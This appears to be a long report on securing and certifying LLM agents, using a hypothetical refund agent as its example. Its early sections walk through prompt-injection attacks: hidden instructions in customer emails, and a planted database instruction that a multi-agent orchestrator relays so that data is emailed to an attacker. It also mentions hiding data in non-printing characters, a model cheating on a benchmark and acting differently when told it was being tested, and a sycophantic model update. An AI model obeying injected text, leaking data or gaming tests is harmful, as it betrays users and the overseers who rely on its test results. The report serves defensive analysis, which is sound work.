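Four rules are enough for refunds because the agent takes only one risky action. An assistant that reads documents, finds colleagues' addresses and emails them summaries is harder to control. If a rule lets it send email, a hidden instruction can make it send the wrong email.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for products that don't depend on trusting the model. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

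| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
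| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees untrusted text; a model without tools reads it, and ordinary code carries the results as sealed variables | Corrupt the value inside a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model with tools writes a whole program that works this way | Corrupt values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

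One of their ten case studies is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture shop. The simplest defence, a classifier that rejects off-topic messages, fails when an attacker combines a furniture question with a forbidden one in the same message. An action selector is safer. It compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs the closest match, but it rejects reasonable requests that the developers did not foresee.

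Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such losses but do not measure them. They conclude that developers can secure agents built for one application but could not secure general-purpose agents in 2025.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, implements the "code, then execute" pattern and adds a reference monitor. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL trusts the user's request and distrusts data from outside. The retailer is worried about the refund agent's own users, so the retailer's standing instruction would have to serve as the trusted request, with the customer's email as untrusted data.

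1. A "privileged" model receives the retailer's instruction and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: extract the order number and the complaint, look up the order, check the delivery date, and request a refund if the policy allows one.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. The program passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns the order number and the type of complaint in a fixed format.
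4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function inspects the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

In the email about the eight-month-old kettle, the hidden note from "head office" reaches only the quarantined model. The note may change the order number or the complaint, but the delivery date comes from the order database and the program does the comparison, so the agent pays no refund. A customer who falsely reports that a new kettle arrived cracked still gets the refund, as they might from a human clerk.

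The tags matter because fixing the program's steps does not protect the values those steps use. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends a message to it. Someone who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the program, but may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The tag records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message.

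The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents everyday tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of these tasks with a security argument attached. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of the injection attacks with comparable task performance.

The loss of utility can be greater on other tasks. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested attacks that substitute a value the user never requested, such as the wrong recipient, but take it from a trusted source. A monitor that checked only where values came from let all 50 attacks through. A CaMeL-style check blocked all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. Their own monitor, which compares each value with what the user requested, also blocked every attack. A retailer whose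 agent rejected about a third of valid requests would need staff to handle them.

### Successors in 2026

Certifying each agent in a system does not certify the system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator assigned their tasks. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

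The first two agents to handle the text treated it as untrusted. The orchestrator then pasted it into its request to the notification agent, which trusts the orchestrator's requests. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness, but only modestly for the strongest models.

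CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states, and a tool called a model checker searches all possible paths for one that breaks a rule. For example, the vendor could require that no path leads to a refund before the program has checked the delivery date. If the model checker finds a bad path, the privileged model receives it as feedback and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject safe programs.

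This helps with certification because CaMeL's interpreter stays the same from one task to the next, while the model may write a new program each time. An evaluator can examine the interpreter in advance, even though the programs it will check have not been written yet.

*Trident* (2026) adds a third model, which writes the policy for each task. That model receives the user's request, a root policy and the tool definitions, but never the untrusted data or the planner's requests. A monitor that is not a model checks every output of all three. This design is more flexible but harder to certify, because the monitor can enforce only the rules it has, and the model that writes the policy may leave one out.

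### Proofs written by a model

Testing the refund code can miss a bug that appears only for an input nobody tried. A machine-checked proof covers every input. Common Criteria requires proofs at its highest level, but few vendors could afford them. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

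In that project, published on October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. They turned these tests into formal statements that no input could cause a crash, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB.

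OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so nobody has to read the proofs or trust the model that wrote them. This resembles a reference monitor, since the model can produce anything and simple code accepts or rejects it.

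As a rough guide to the labor saved, Theorem reports translating the 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with verification, in about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Textbook exercises are tidier than commercial software, so the refund agent's vendor should not expect the same 350-fold gain. But even a tenfold gain would make a proof of a small payment module practical for many vendors.

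The refund code would need a proof of a different property, because code that never crashes can still pay a million dollars to anybody who asks. The vendor would have to prove that the code pays at most one refund per order, of at most $100, for every possible sequence of requests. Agenra shows that something similar is feasible, since its monitor has a core with proofs attached and blocks forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

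The proofs also rest on assumptions. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the things the Anthropic proofs leave out. The test with two simultaneous requests is still necessary, because a proof about one request at a time would miss that bug. The libraries were compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

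As proofs become easier to produce, the evaluator's work shifts to checking the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. For example, a vendor might prove that every refund is at most $100 but forget to limit the number of refunds per order. The proof is valid, but a thief could still collect a thousand refunds on one order. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends naming the proved properties instead of calling software "formally verified", which is good advice for certificates too.

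### What the monitor cannot prevent

The refund rules limit payments but not what the agent writes to customers. A subverted model could email a customer a link to a fake payment page from the retailer's real address. Even without an attacker, the model could give a customer the wrong refund date. The vendor could have ordinary code write the messages from fixed templates, but then the agent could not answer unusual questions.

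Bad decisions within the rules can cost more than theft. Suppose 3,000 of the month's emails ask for refunds averaging $38, and the model wrongly approves one in ten. The retailer loses $11,400 a month, more than twice what the thief with 50 orders could take. The model may also refuse customers who are owed money, and the requirement doesn't forbid that.

Data can leak through channels that the agent needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model drafting a reply could hide sensitive data in it in non-printing characters. Limiting the refund agent's lookups to the customer's own orders reduces the data that could be stolen. Even a refusal can leak information, a problem that *Causality Laundering* addresses. If the monitor returned different errors for a missing order and another customer's order, an attacker could find out which order numbers exist.

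Some products are useful because of their broad access. A programming assistant, for example, reads documentation from the web, installs packages and changes code. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for such an assistant, the main model receives only a formal description of outside code, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. This leaves out the explanations and examples that a programmer would want the assistant to read.

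A critic could therefore object that the certificate would leave out what buyers care about. The retailer wants an agent that settles complaints fairly, but the evaluator would have examined only a payment module. Similarly, the IBM 4758's hardware was sound and certified, but its keys could be extracted through software outside the evaluation boundary.

The vendor lists the model among the threats in the refund requirement, so the evaluator tests for a successful injection and the $5,000 limit still holds when one occurs. If the vendor instead excluded the model by assuming that it behaves, one successful injection would make the certificate worthless. The retailer can compare the $5,000 limit with the wages the agent saves.

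The objection is much stronger for products whose harm comes through text. A chatbot that answers medical questions makes no payments and may have no tools, so a monitor would have almost nothing to limit, and a hospital would learn very little from the chatbot's certificate.

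## What happens to a certificate when the product changes?

The refund code can limit what a thief can steal to $5,000, but evaluators can vouch only for the version they tested, and the vendor may release a new one a week later.

Makers of certified routers and encryption modules have had this problem for decades. Patel points out that schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to an updated product, but that attackers move faster. When a product needs an urgent patch, some organisations therefore install it and lose the certificate's coverage, while others keep the certified version with its known vulnerability. The Canadian advice on Citrix NetScaler was to install a newer build that had no certificate.

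NIST's notice *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated December 4, 2026) explains that a patched encryption module is no longer the validated one. It still strongly recommends patching, then sending the new version to a laboratory for an expedited review. NIST leaves the decision to each agency because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

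### Minor and major changes

Common Criteria handles product updates through a procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis report, and the vendor and the certification body agree whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the vendor runs its own tests and the certification body extends the certificate to the new version. If it is major, an evaluator has to examine the product again, reusing earlier results where possible.

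The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), European guidance on smart cards, gives examples of minor and major changes. Changing a card's error codes is usually minor, and changing how it checks a PIN is major. Moving production of an unchanged chip design to another factory is typically major too, because the new chips may leak secrets through their physical behaviour. Moving an unchanged language model to another company's servers is a similar kind of change.

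The guidance also warns that extending a certificate in this way does not account for attacks discovered since the original evaluation. A recently dated extension may therefore rely on an old search for vulnerabilities.

In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* added the distinction between minor and major changes to the rules for EUCC, the European certification scheme. Its examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability, so the most urgent patches need an evaluator. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. The EUCC rules, as published on Lexaris, partly address this problem by letting a certification include the vendor's patching process, provided that somebody has assessed it.

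By contrast, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, treats fixing vulnerabilities as routine work that does not count as a significant change. Both positions make sense, because the two schemes assess different things. A Common Criteria evaluator examined particular code, and the fix replaces some of it. FedRAMP's assessors look at how a company runs its service, including how it patches.

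Common Criteria buyers cannot easily check whether a vendor was right to call a change minor, because the impact analysis report is confidential. There is also little sign that schemes end certificates early when a flaw emerges. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of them (about 5%) belonged to products with a known vulnerability, compared with 7% of all certificates.

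FIPS 140 sorts changes more finely. The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has twelve kinds of submission, including these:

| Change to the module | What the laboratory tests |
|---|---|
| New contact details for the vendor | Nothing |
| Code that does not affect security | The requirements that the change touches |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Those requirements, plus a short set of standard tests |
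| Same module on a new operating system | The full set of standard tests, and the algorithms again |
| Security changes of less than 30% | The requirements that the change touches, plus the full set |
| Larger changes | Everything, as for a new module |

The laboratory calculates the 30% separately for categories such as algorithms, keys and services. For example, changing two of ten security services is a 20% change. This measure is easy to check but crude, because a bad change to the most important service counts the same as a harmless change to another.

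Two features are worth copying. A laboratory has to handle every submission, so the vendor cannot classify a change on its own. Once a vendor fixes a vulnerability by the fast route, the flawed version normally loses its validation.

Software can still change faster than reviewers can certify it. In February 2026, version 1.0.0 of the Go encryption module was still in review, although version 1.26.0 already had the certificate for its algorithms, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

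### What can change in the refund agent

A router's vendor decides when its software changes. The refund agent's vendor controls only some of the parts.

| Part | Who controls it | Who would notice a change | Do earlier tests still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model company; the vendor can choose among the versions on offer | The vendor, if it asks for a version by its exact name | Only the tests of the refund code |
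| Provider's serving software | The model company | Possibly nobody, until answers get worse | Uncertain for anything the model writes |
| System prompt | The vendor | The vendor, or anyone who compares checksums | Tests of the refund code do; error and attack rates may not |
| Retrieved documents | The retailer | The retailer's staff, but perhaps not the vendor | Mostly, for emails on other subjects |
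| Tools | The vendor | The vendor, or an evaluator who lists the account's permissions | For the old tools, unless the new one offers a way round their limits |
| Filters | The vendor or a supplier | The vendor, unless the supplier updates them silently | Not for attacks that the filter was meant to stop |

Successive versions of a model can behave quite differently. In peralice's small experiment, telling the model that it was in a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but made little difference to Fable 5.1, so someone who had tested only 5.1 would have expected almost no effect on 5.2. A new version may well be safer, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra suggest, but the old measurements would still be wrong for it.

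Companies can also miss a change in how their own models behave. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Its pre-release tests had looked good, but none measured that fault. A refund agent with the same fault might grant refunds just because customers insisted.

Model companies let customers pin a dated version so that new releases don't reach them automatically. Pinning keeps the model the same, but the servers that run it can still change. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three faults in its serving systems had made Claude's answers worse during the previous weeks. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model went to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the problem.

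Model providers also retire pinned versions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, so the refund agent's vendor could lose its model before a Common Criteria evaluator had finished testing it. A router's owner can keep the certified version and accept the risk, but the vendor can do that only if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

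### Alternatives to certifying one version

Patel raises the possibility of certifying the process that produces the software and examining a sample of releases. Much of a SOC 2 audit already works this way. If the vendor makes 50 releases a year and the evaluator picks four at random, a bad release has an 8% chance of being examined. The retailer would learn that the vendor usually tests its releases, but would have no assurance about this week's release.

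Patel's other candidate is to certify a small, stable core and let everything around it change. If the core were the refund code, the vendor could replace the model every month and the $5,000 limit would still hold. But the certificate would not cover the agent's decisions within the limit. Patel thinks both ideas give up part of what a certificate now means, and neither is ready for a scheme to use yet.

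The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device prepare for foreseeable changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for the refund agent might allow any new model that passes an agreed set of tests.

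Under a plan like that, the maker does its own testing, so nobody independent checks each release before it ships. The plan also covers only the changes somebody anticipated. A maker that trains its own model can describe the next version in some detail, but a vendor that rents one doesn't know what the model company will change.

NIST is trying to make the evidence faster to process. On the server that Celi and colleagues describe, a laboratory enters a module's type and security level, and software works out which test requirements apply and which still lack evidence. The server also produces the module's security document from structured data. By April 2025, Celi and colleagues had added automatic checks that immediately alert the laboratory to inconsistencies a government reviewer would otherwise have to find, though this was still a demonstration. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic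 Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* lists a talk on how to adopt the system among the April 2026 sessions.

FedRAMP's 20x programme, which began in 2025, applies a similar idea to cloud services. Companies use automated checks to show that their controls work, instead of describing them in long documents. Either approach could save the refund agent's vendor months of paperwork. A program could confirm every night that the agent's account still cannot change prices.

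Automation works best where a check has a definite answer. NIST's project found that some of its test evidence still needs manual work. Passing a stored list of attacks is also weak evidence that a product can resist an attacker who adapts. The vendor runs the system that reports the results, so someone independent has to verify the reports.

The simplest answer is to retest on fixed dates, as AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, does every quarter. Scheduled tests catch changes that nobody announced, but a faulty version can stay in use until the next test. A vendor that knows the date can also postpone a risky release until the day after.

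### A retest rule for the refund agent

The vendor and the evaluator could combine these methods by agreeing in advance which changes need which tests. The automated tests might consist of the refund-code script, several thousand ordinary emails and known attacks. In the full set of tests, experts would also try to break the agent with new attacks.

| Change | Tests to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
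| New model version, or the same model on another company's servers | Full set | Any measured rate may have shifted |
| New tool, or a new source of text that outsiders can write, such as product reviews | Full set | An attacker gains a target or a way in |
| System prompt or filter | All automated tests | One sentence can change which refunds the agent pays |
| Returns policy | Ordinary emails on the affected rule, plus known attacks that cite the policy | Most other answers should stay the same |
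| Refund code or a library it uses | Refund-code script | The text that reaches the model stays the same |
| New orders, or a new address on the vendor's invoices | None | The tests already use varied orders, and invoices never reach the model |

The evaluator would run the full set. The vendor could run the rest itself, but the evaluator should keep some of the test emails secret and try them on a few releases chosen at random. Otherwise the vendor could tune the prompt until the agent passed on test emails it already knew.

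Suppose that in one year the vendor changes the model twice, adds one tool and edits the prompt or a filter 40 times. The automated tests cost $500 a run, and the experts work for 100 hours at $200 an hour. The full set therefore costs $20,500, and the year costs

3 × $20,500 + 40 × $500 = $81,500

Running the full set after each of the 43 changes would cost $881,500. Running it once a quarter would cost $82,000, almost the same as under the rule, but a bad edit to the prompt could go untested for up to three months.

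The rule needs an exception for emergencies. If a thief finds wording that tricks the application into paying them, the vendor should block it immediately and run the tests within, say, three days, in line with NIST's advice to patch first. Until the results arrive, the certificate's public entry should mark the new version as untested. The exploited version should lose its certificate, as a flawed encryption module normally does.

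It also needs protection against a run of small edits. Each of the 40 changes to the prompt might pass the automated tests while the agent gradually becomes easier to fool in ways that only an expert would find. The European rule recognizes that minor changes can add up, and on the same principle the vendor could need a full set after every 20 edits. In this example, that would add at most two full sets, or $41,000, to the year's bill.

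None of these triggers works if the vendor doesn't know about a change, such as a fault on the model company's servers. To detect such changes, the vendor could run the same 500 ordinary emails through the product every night and compare the percentage of wrong decisions. This would reveal a jump from 2% to 5%, but not a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%.

Finally, an agent that nobody has changed can still become easier to attack, because attackers learn new methods. The European Commission's 2025 amendment provides for reassessing an unchanged product when the threats around it change. The certification body can then confirm, extend or withdraw the certificate. For the refund agent, that means running the full set at least once a year, with attacks that were not available the year before.

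## What do existing AI certificates and official approvals test?

The refund agent's vendor cannot yet buy a certificate with such a retest rule, but it can get one of several certificates written for AI. The European Union, China and the United States have also each created an official regime for AI. For each certificate or regime, the retailer would want to know who examined what, who paid for it, what counts as passing, how long the result lasts, and how much of it outsiders may read.

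### AIUC-1: attacks on the product

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are products where a model takes actions as well as writing text. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. It comes closest to what the retailer needs because testers attack the product itself.

arc42's *AIUC-1* groups the requirements into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) counts 51 requirements and mentions that AIUC merged two of them in the first quarter of 2026. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 for the January 2026 version, which fits if those two were merged into other requirements. The list may therefore change between a vendor's preparation and its audit.

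Staff of AIUC and of the audit firm Schellman explained the evidence in a podcast episode, *AIUC-1*. There are three kinds, and for the refund agent they might look like this:

- Adversarial testing: testers run thousands of simulated attacks, which could include emails with hidden instructions.
- Technical controls: a reviewer reads the code that enforces the $100 limit.
- Policies: the vendor shows who must respond, and how fast, when the agent pays a thief.

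The first two go well beyond a SOC 2 audit. The third is familiar paperwork. Aguardic, a compliance software vendor, separates the requirements that software can enforce from those that people must produce evidence for.

The certificate lasts a year, provided that the product keeps passing technical tests at least every three months.

According to the podcast's summary, nobody can turn AIUC-1 into a cheap commodity because "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". This is somewhat persuasive after the Delve affair, since a consultant can write one access policy for 500 companies but has to attack each company's agent separately to learn how it responds.

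Still, a "pass" depends on several choices that the result doesn't show. AIUC-1 specifies what the vendor must test and how often, but it doesn't set one maximum failure rate for every product. Suppose the testers send the refund agent 3,000 attacks, made from 60 templates with 50 variations each, and none succeeds. If the correlation within a template is 0.2, those attacks are equivalent to about 278 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate is 1.1%. At that rate, a thief who sent 1,000 such emails could still collect about 11 refunds, or $1,100, and one who adapted the wording might collect far more.

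Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the test. LatticeFlow AI links the controls in AI standards to evaluations that a product can pass or fail, but its entry for AIUC-1 has no such links yet, which may only mean that the company has not added them. Under exact conformance in Common Criteria, by contrast, every laboratory works from the same published tests. Keeping the attack wordings secret makes it harder for a vendor to prepare for them, but buyers then depend on the tester's report.

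That report is one of the scheme's better features. It runs to about 100 pages and replaces about 70% of the questions buyers usually send to vendors, according to an estimate in the podcast's summary, though the estimate comes from people who sell the certificate. Even so, a retailer that can read 100 pages on how the agent behaved is better off than a Common Criteria customer, who never sees the laboratory's technical report.

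ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, was the first to be certified, according to Aguardic. In May 2026, Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting and advisory firms, announced a certificate after an audit by Schellman. In its press release, the company described the certificate as validating that the agents "operate safely", but Schellman could confirm only that they met AIUC's requirements when the testers examined them. Too few products are certified yet to repeat Edelman's study of website seals and check whether certified agents have fewer incidents than others.

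### One company, several roles

Schellman describes AIUC-1 as the work of a consortium of more than 60 security leaders from large companies. By March 2026, Aguardic put the number at over 100 and named Cisco, MITRE, Stanford and Anthropic among the technical contributors. arc42 warns that AIUC-1 is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can take advice from many contributors and still make the decisions itself.

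AIUC writes the standard, tests the products, authorises the auditors and issues the certificates, and it also has an interest in the insurance that goes with them. Common Criteria divides similar work among an international standards body, commercial laboratories and a government certifier. If AIUC set a requirement too low, there would be no separate certifier to object. Schellman provides some independence as the auditor, but it was the first firm AIUC authorised, and it promotes AIUC-1 to its own clients.

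AIUC's answer is insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, which the podcast's summary says gives the tester "skin in the game". An insurer that passes a bad refund agent may have to pay for the stolen money, whereas a laboratory keeps its fee even if it passes a bad router.

As an invented example, suppose the vendor pays $50,000 for testing and certification and $20,000 for a year's insurance. The agent has a flaw that careful testers would find. If the flaw stays in the product, there is a 10% chance of a $400,000 claim, an expected cost of $40,000.

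| What happens | Tester that earns only the fee | Tester that also insures the product |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw, and the vendor fixes it | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Misses the flaw and issues the certificate | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Finds the flaw, and the vendor takes its business elsewhere | $0 | $0 |

The insurance gives the tester a $40,000 incentive to look harder, which an ordinary laboratory lacks. But if the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, the tester still earns more by passing the product than by losing the customer, unless expected claims exceed $70,000.

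It also matters who pays the claims. At Lloyd's, an insurance marketplace, firms that arrange policies often earn a commission while groups of investors bear the losses. If AIUC earned a 15% commission and paid no claims, it would receive $53,000 whether or not it found the flaw. It would still have an incentive to keep the investors willing to offer cover, but that incentive operates slowly.

One precedent is UL, which began in 1894 with money from fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical products caused fires. Fires were common, so insurers could soon tell from their claims whether the tests were any good. Insurers of AI agents have much less to learn from so far, as OWASP's low count of prompt injection incidents suggests. Some harms would also never become claims. If the refund agent turns down customers who are owed $38, few will sue, and the insurer probably won't hear about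 it.

The insurance argument is sound but limited. TRUSTe lost nothing when a site with its seal sent visitors junk mail, but an insurer would have lost money. A retailer considering an AIUC-1 certificate should ask whether the vendor bought the insurance, what the policy excludes, and who pays the first part of any loss.

### Adding the attacks to SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

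For the refund agent, the combination covers the most obvious gap in SOC 2. The SOC 2 auditor would establish whether the vendor removed former employees' accounts and whether somebody checked the refund log each month. The AIUC-1 testers would try to make the agent pay refunds it shouldn't. A retailer needs both, because a thief could use either a former engineer's password or white text.

The combination does less to prevent dishonest audits. If DeepDelver's allegations are right, the audit firms that signed the Delve reports never did the tests. Attack testing leaves better evidence than a meeting does, since each attack has a text, a time and an entry in the payment log, and a second tester can resend some of the emails. Faking those records would take more effort than copying a paragraph. But Delve allegedly also sold DeepDelver's company a 200-hour penetration test that never happened,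 so somebody would still have to check the records.

The AICPA's peer reviewers would be the natural people to check this, but they are accountants. They can see that five audit files contain identical wording, but judging whether 3,000 attacks on an agent were varied enough takes a different skill. Desai makes a similar point about the whole field, arguing that technical evaluators understand attacks, assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither background alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells these services, but this argument would require the firm to hire more people.

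The SOC 2 audit can also provide some evidence about the months between two AIUC-1 tests. If the vendor has a control that requires staff to run their own attacks before releasing a new prompt, the accountant can test whether they do.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the company

A vendor may instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, roles and regular reviews a company uses to run part of its business. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI that ISO 27001 takes to information security.

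According to the online reference page *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard's annex has 38 controls, on subjects such as data governance, reducing bias and managing suppliers. The page also says that the standard has no technical security controls and leaves those to ISO 27001. Each company decides which controls apply to it and justifies any it leaves out.

Suppose the refund agent's vendor writes in its risk assessment that hidden instructions in emails will probably succeed occasionally, that each success costs at most $100, and that management accepts this risk. The auditor checks that the vendor followed its own method, that someone with authority signed the decision, and that management reviews it regularly. The vendor can then receive a valid certificate without anyone having sent the agent a test email.

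Independent certification bodies issue these certificates, normally for three years with a check every year, and the client pays. Schellman says it was the first body that ANAB, the American accreditation body, accredited to issue them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. The rules on audit time are useful because they limit how far certifiers can compete by doing less work, but the audit still doesn't test the product.

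The certificate can still be useful, because a vendor with a working management system is more likely to know which model version it runs and to have assigned someone to handle incidents.

Two other private schemes come from UL and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. UL 3115 sets requirements for products with AI built in. Companies can assess themselves against the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix or bring in an auditor. The Alliance counts seven AI-specific controls in the matrix that AIUC-1's version for the second quarter of 2026 lacked. One requires a defence against prompt injection, and another requires a list of the services a product depends on, which would help with the refund agent's rented model. However, the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* begins with a more traditional control on the company's own audit policies, and the auditor checks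 it by verifying that the policies exist for each cloud environment.

### The EU AI Act: duties without numbers

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. The list covers the hiring system that might read a hidden instruction in a CV, but not an agent that issues refunds for kettles.

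Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article also requires technical measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attempts to extract confidential data, and inputs designed to make the model err. The hidden note in the CV would be an attack of the last kind, although the article does not mention prompt injection.

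Article 15 sets no pass mark, so "appropriate" could mean that one hidden note in 50 succeeds, or one in 50,000. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, dealt with quality management. The draft on cybersecurity was still in preparation.

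Those delays have pushed back the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps would call this a supplier's declaration of conformity. The Act backs it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An outside body has to take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices.

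A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that for most listed uses no authority has approved the plan.

#### What a cybersecurity certificate adds

Under Article 42 of the Act, a high-risk system with a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. The scheme's reference must be listed in the Official Journal. The main existing scheme of this kind is EUCC, the European version of Common Criteria.

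The presumption therefore covers only the claims in the Security Target. If the maker of the hiring system has it evaluated on claims about logins, encryption and audit logs, the certificate creates a presumption on those points but not on hidden notes in CVs. To extend the presumption to prompt injection, the maker would have to claim resistance to it, and one easy attack could then make the product fail the evaluation.

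Article 42 is better for those four words, because without them a certificate like the one for Oracle's database could have been accepted in place of tests that nobody had run.

### China: pass marks in figures

China's national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, includes the numbers that the EU left out. It took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but the authorities use such requirements when deciding whether to register public services.

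The provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive services such as medical advice. It then draws a sample of the questions and has people or software judge the service's answers. The provider also compiles at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set guards against a service that passes by refusing everything.

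The table adds the 95% upper confidence bound for a service that passes with the most failures allowed, on the generous assumption that the questions are an independent random sample.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | True failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 | 90% acceptable | 11.7% |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | 95% refused | 7.6% |
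| Questions to answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 7.6% |
| Training text, checked by hand | 4,000 | 96% acceptable | 4.5% |

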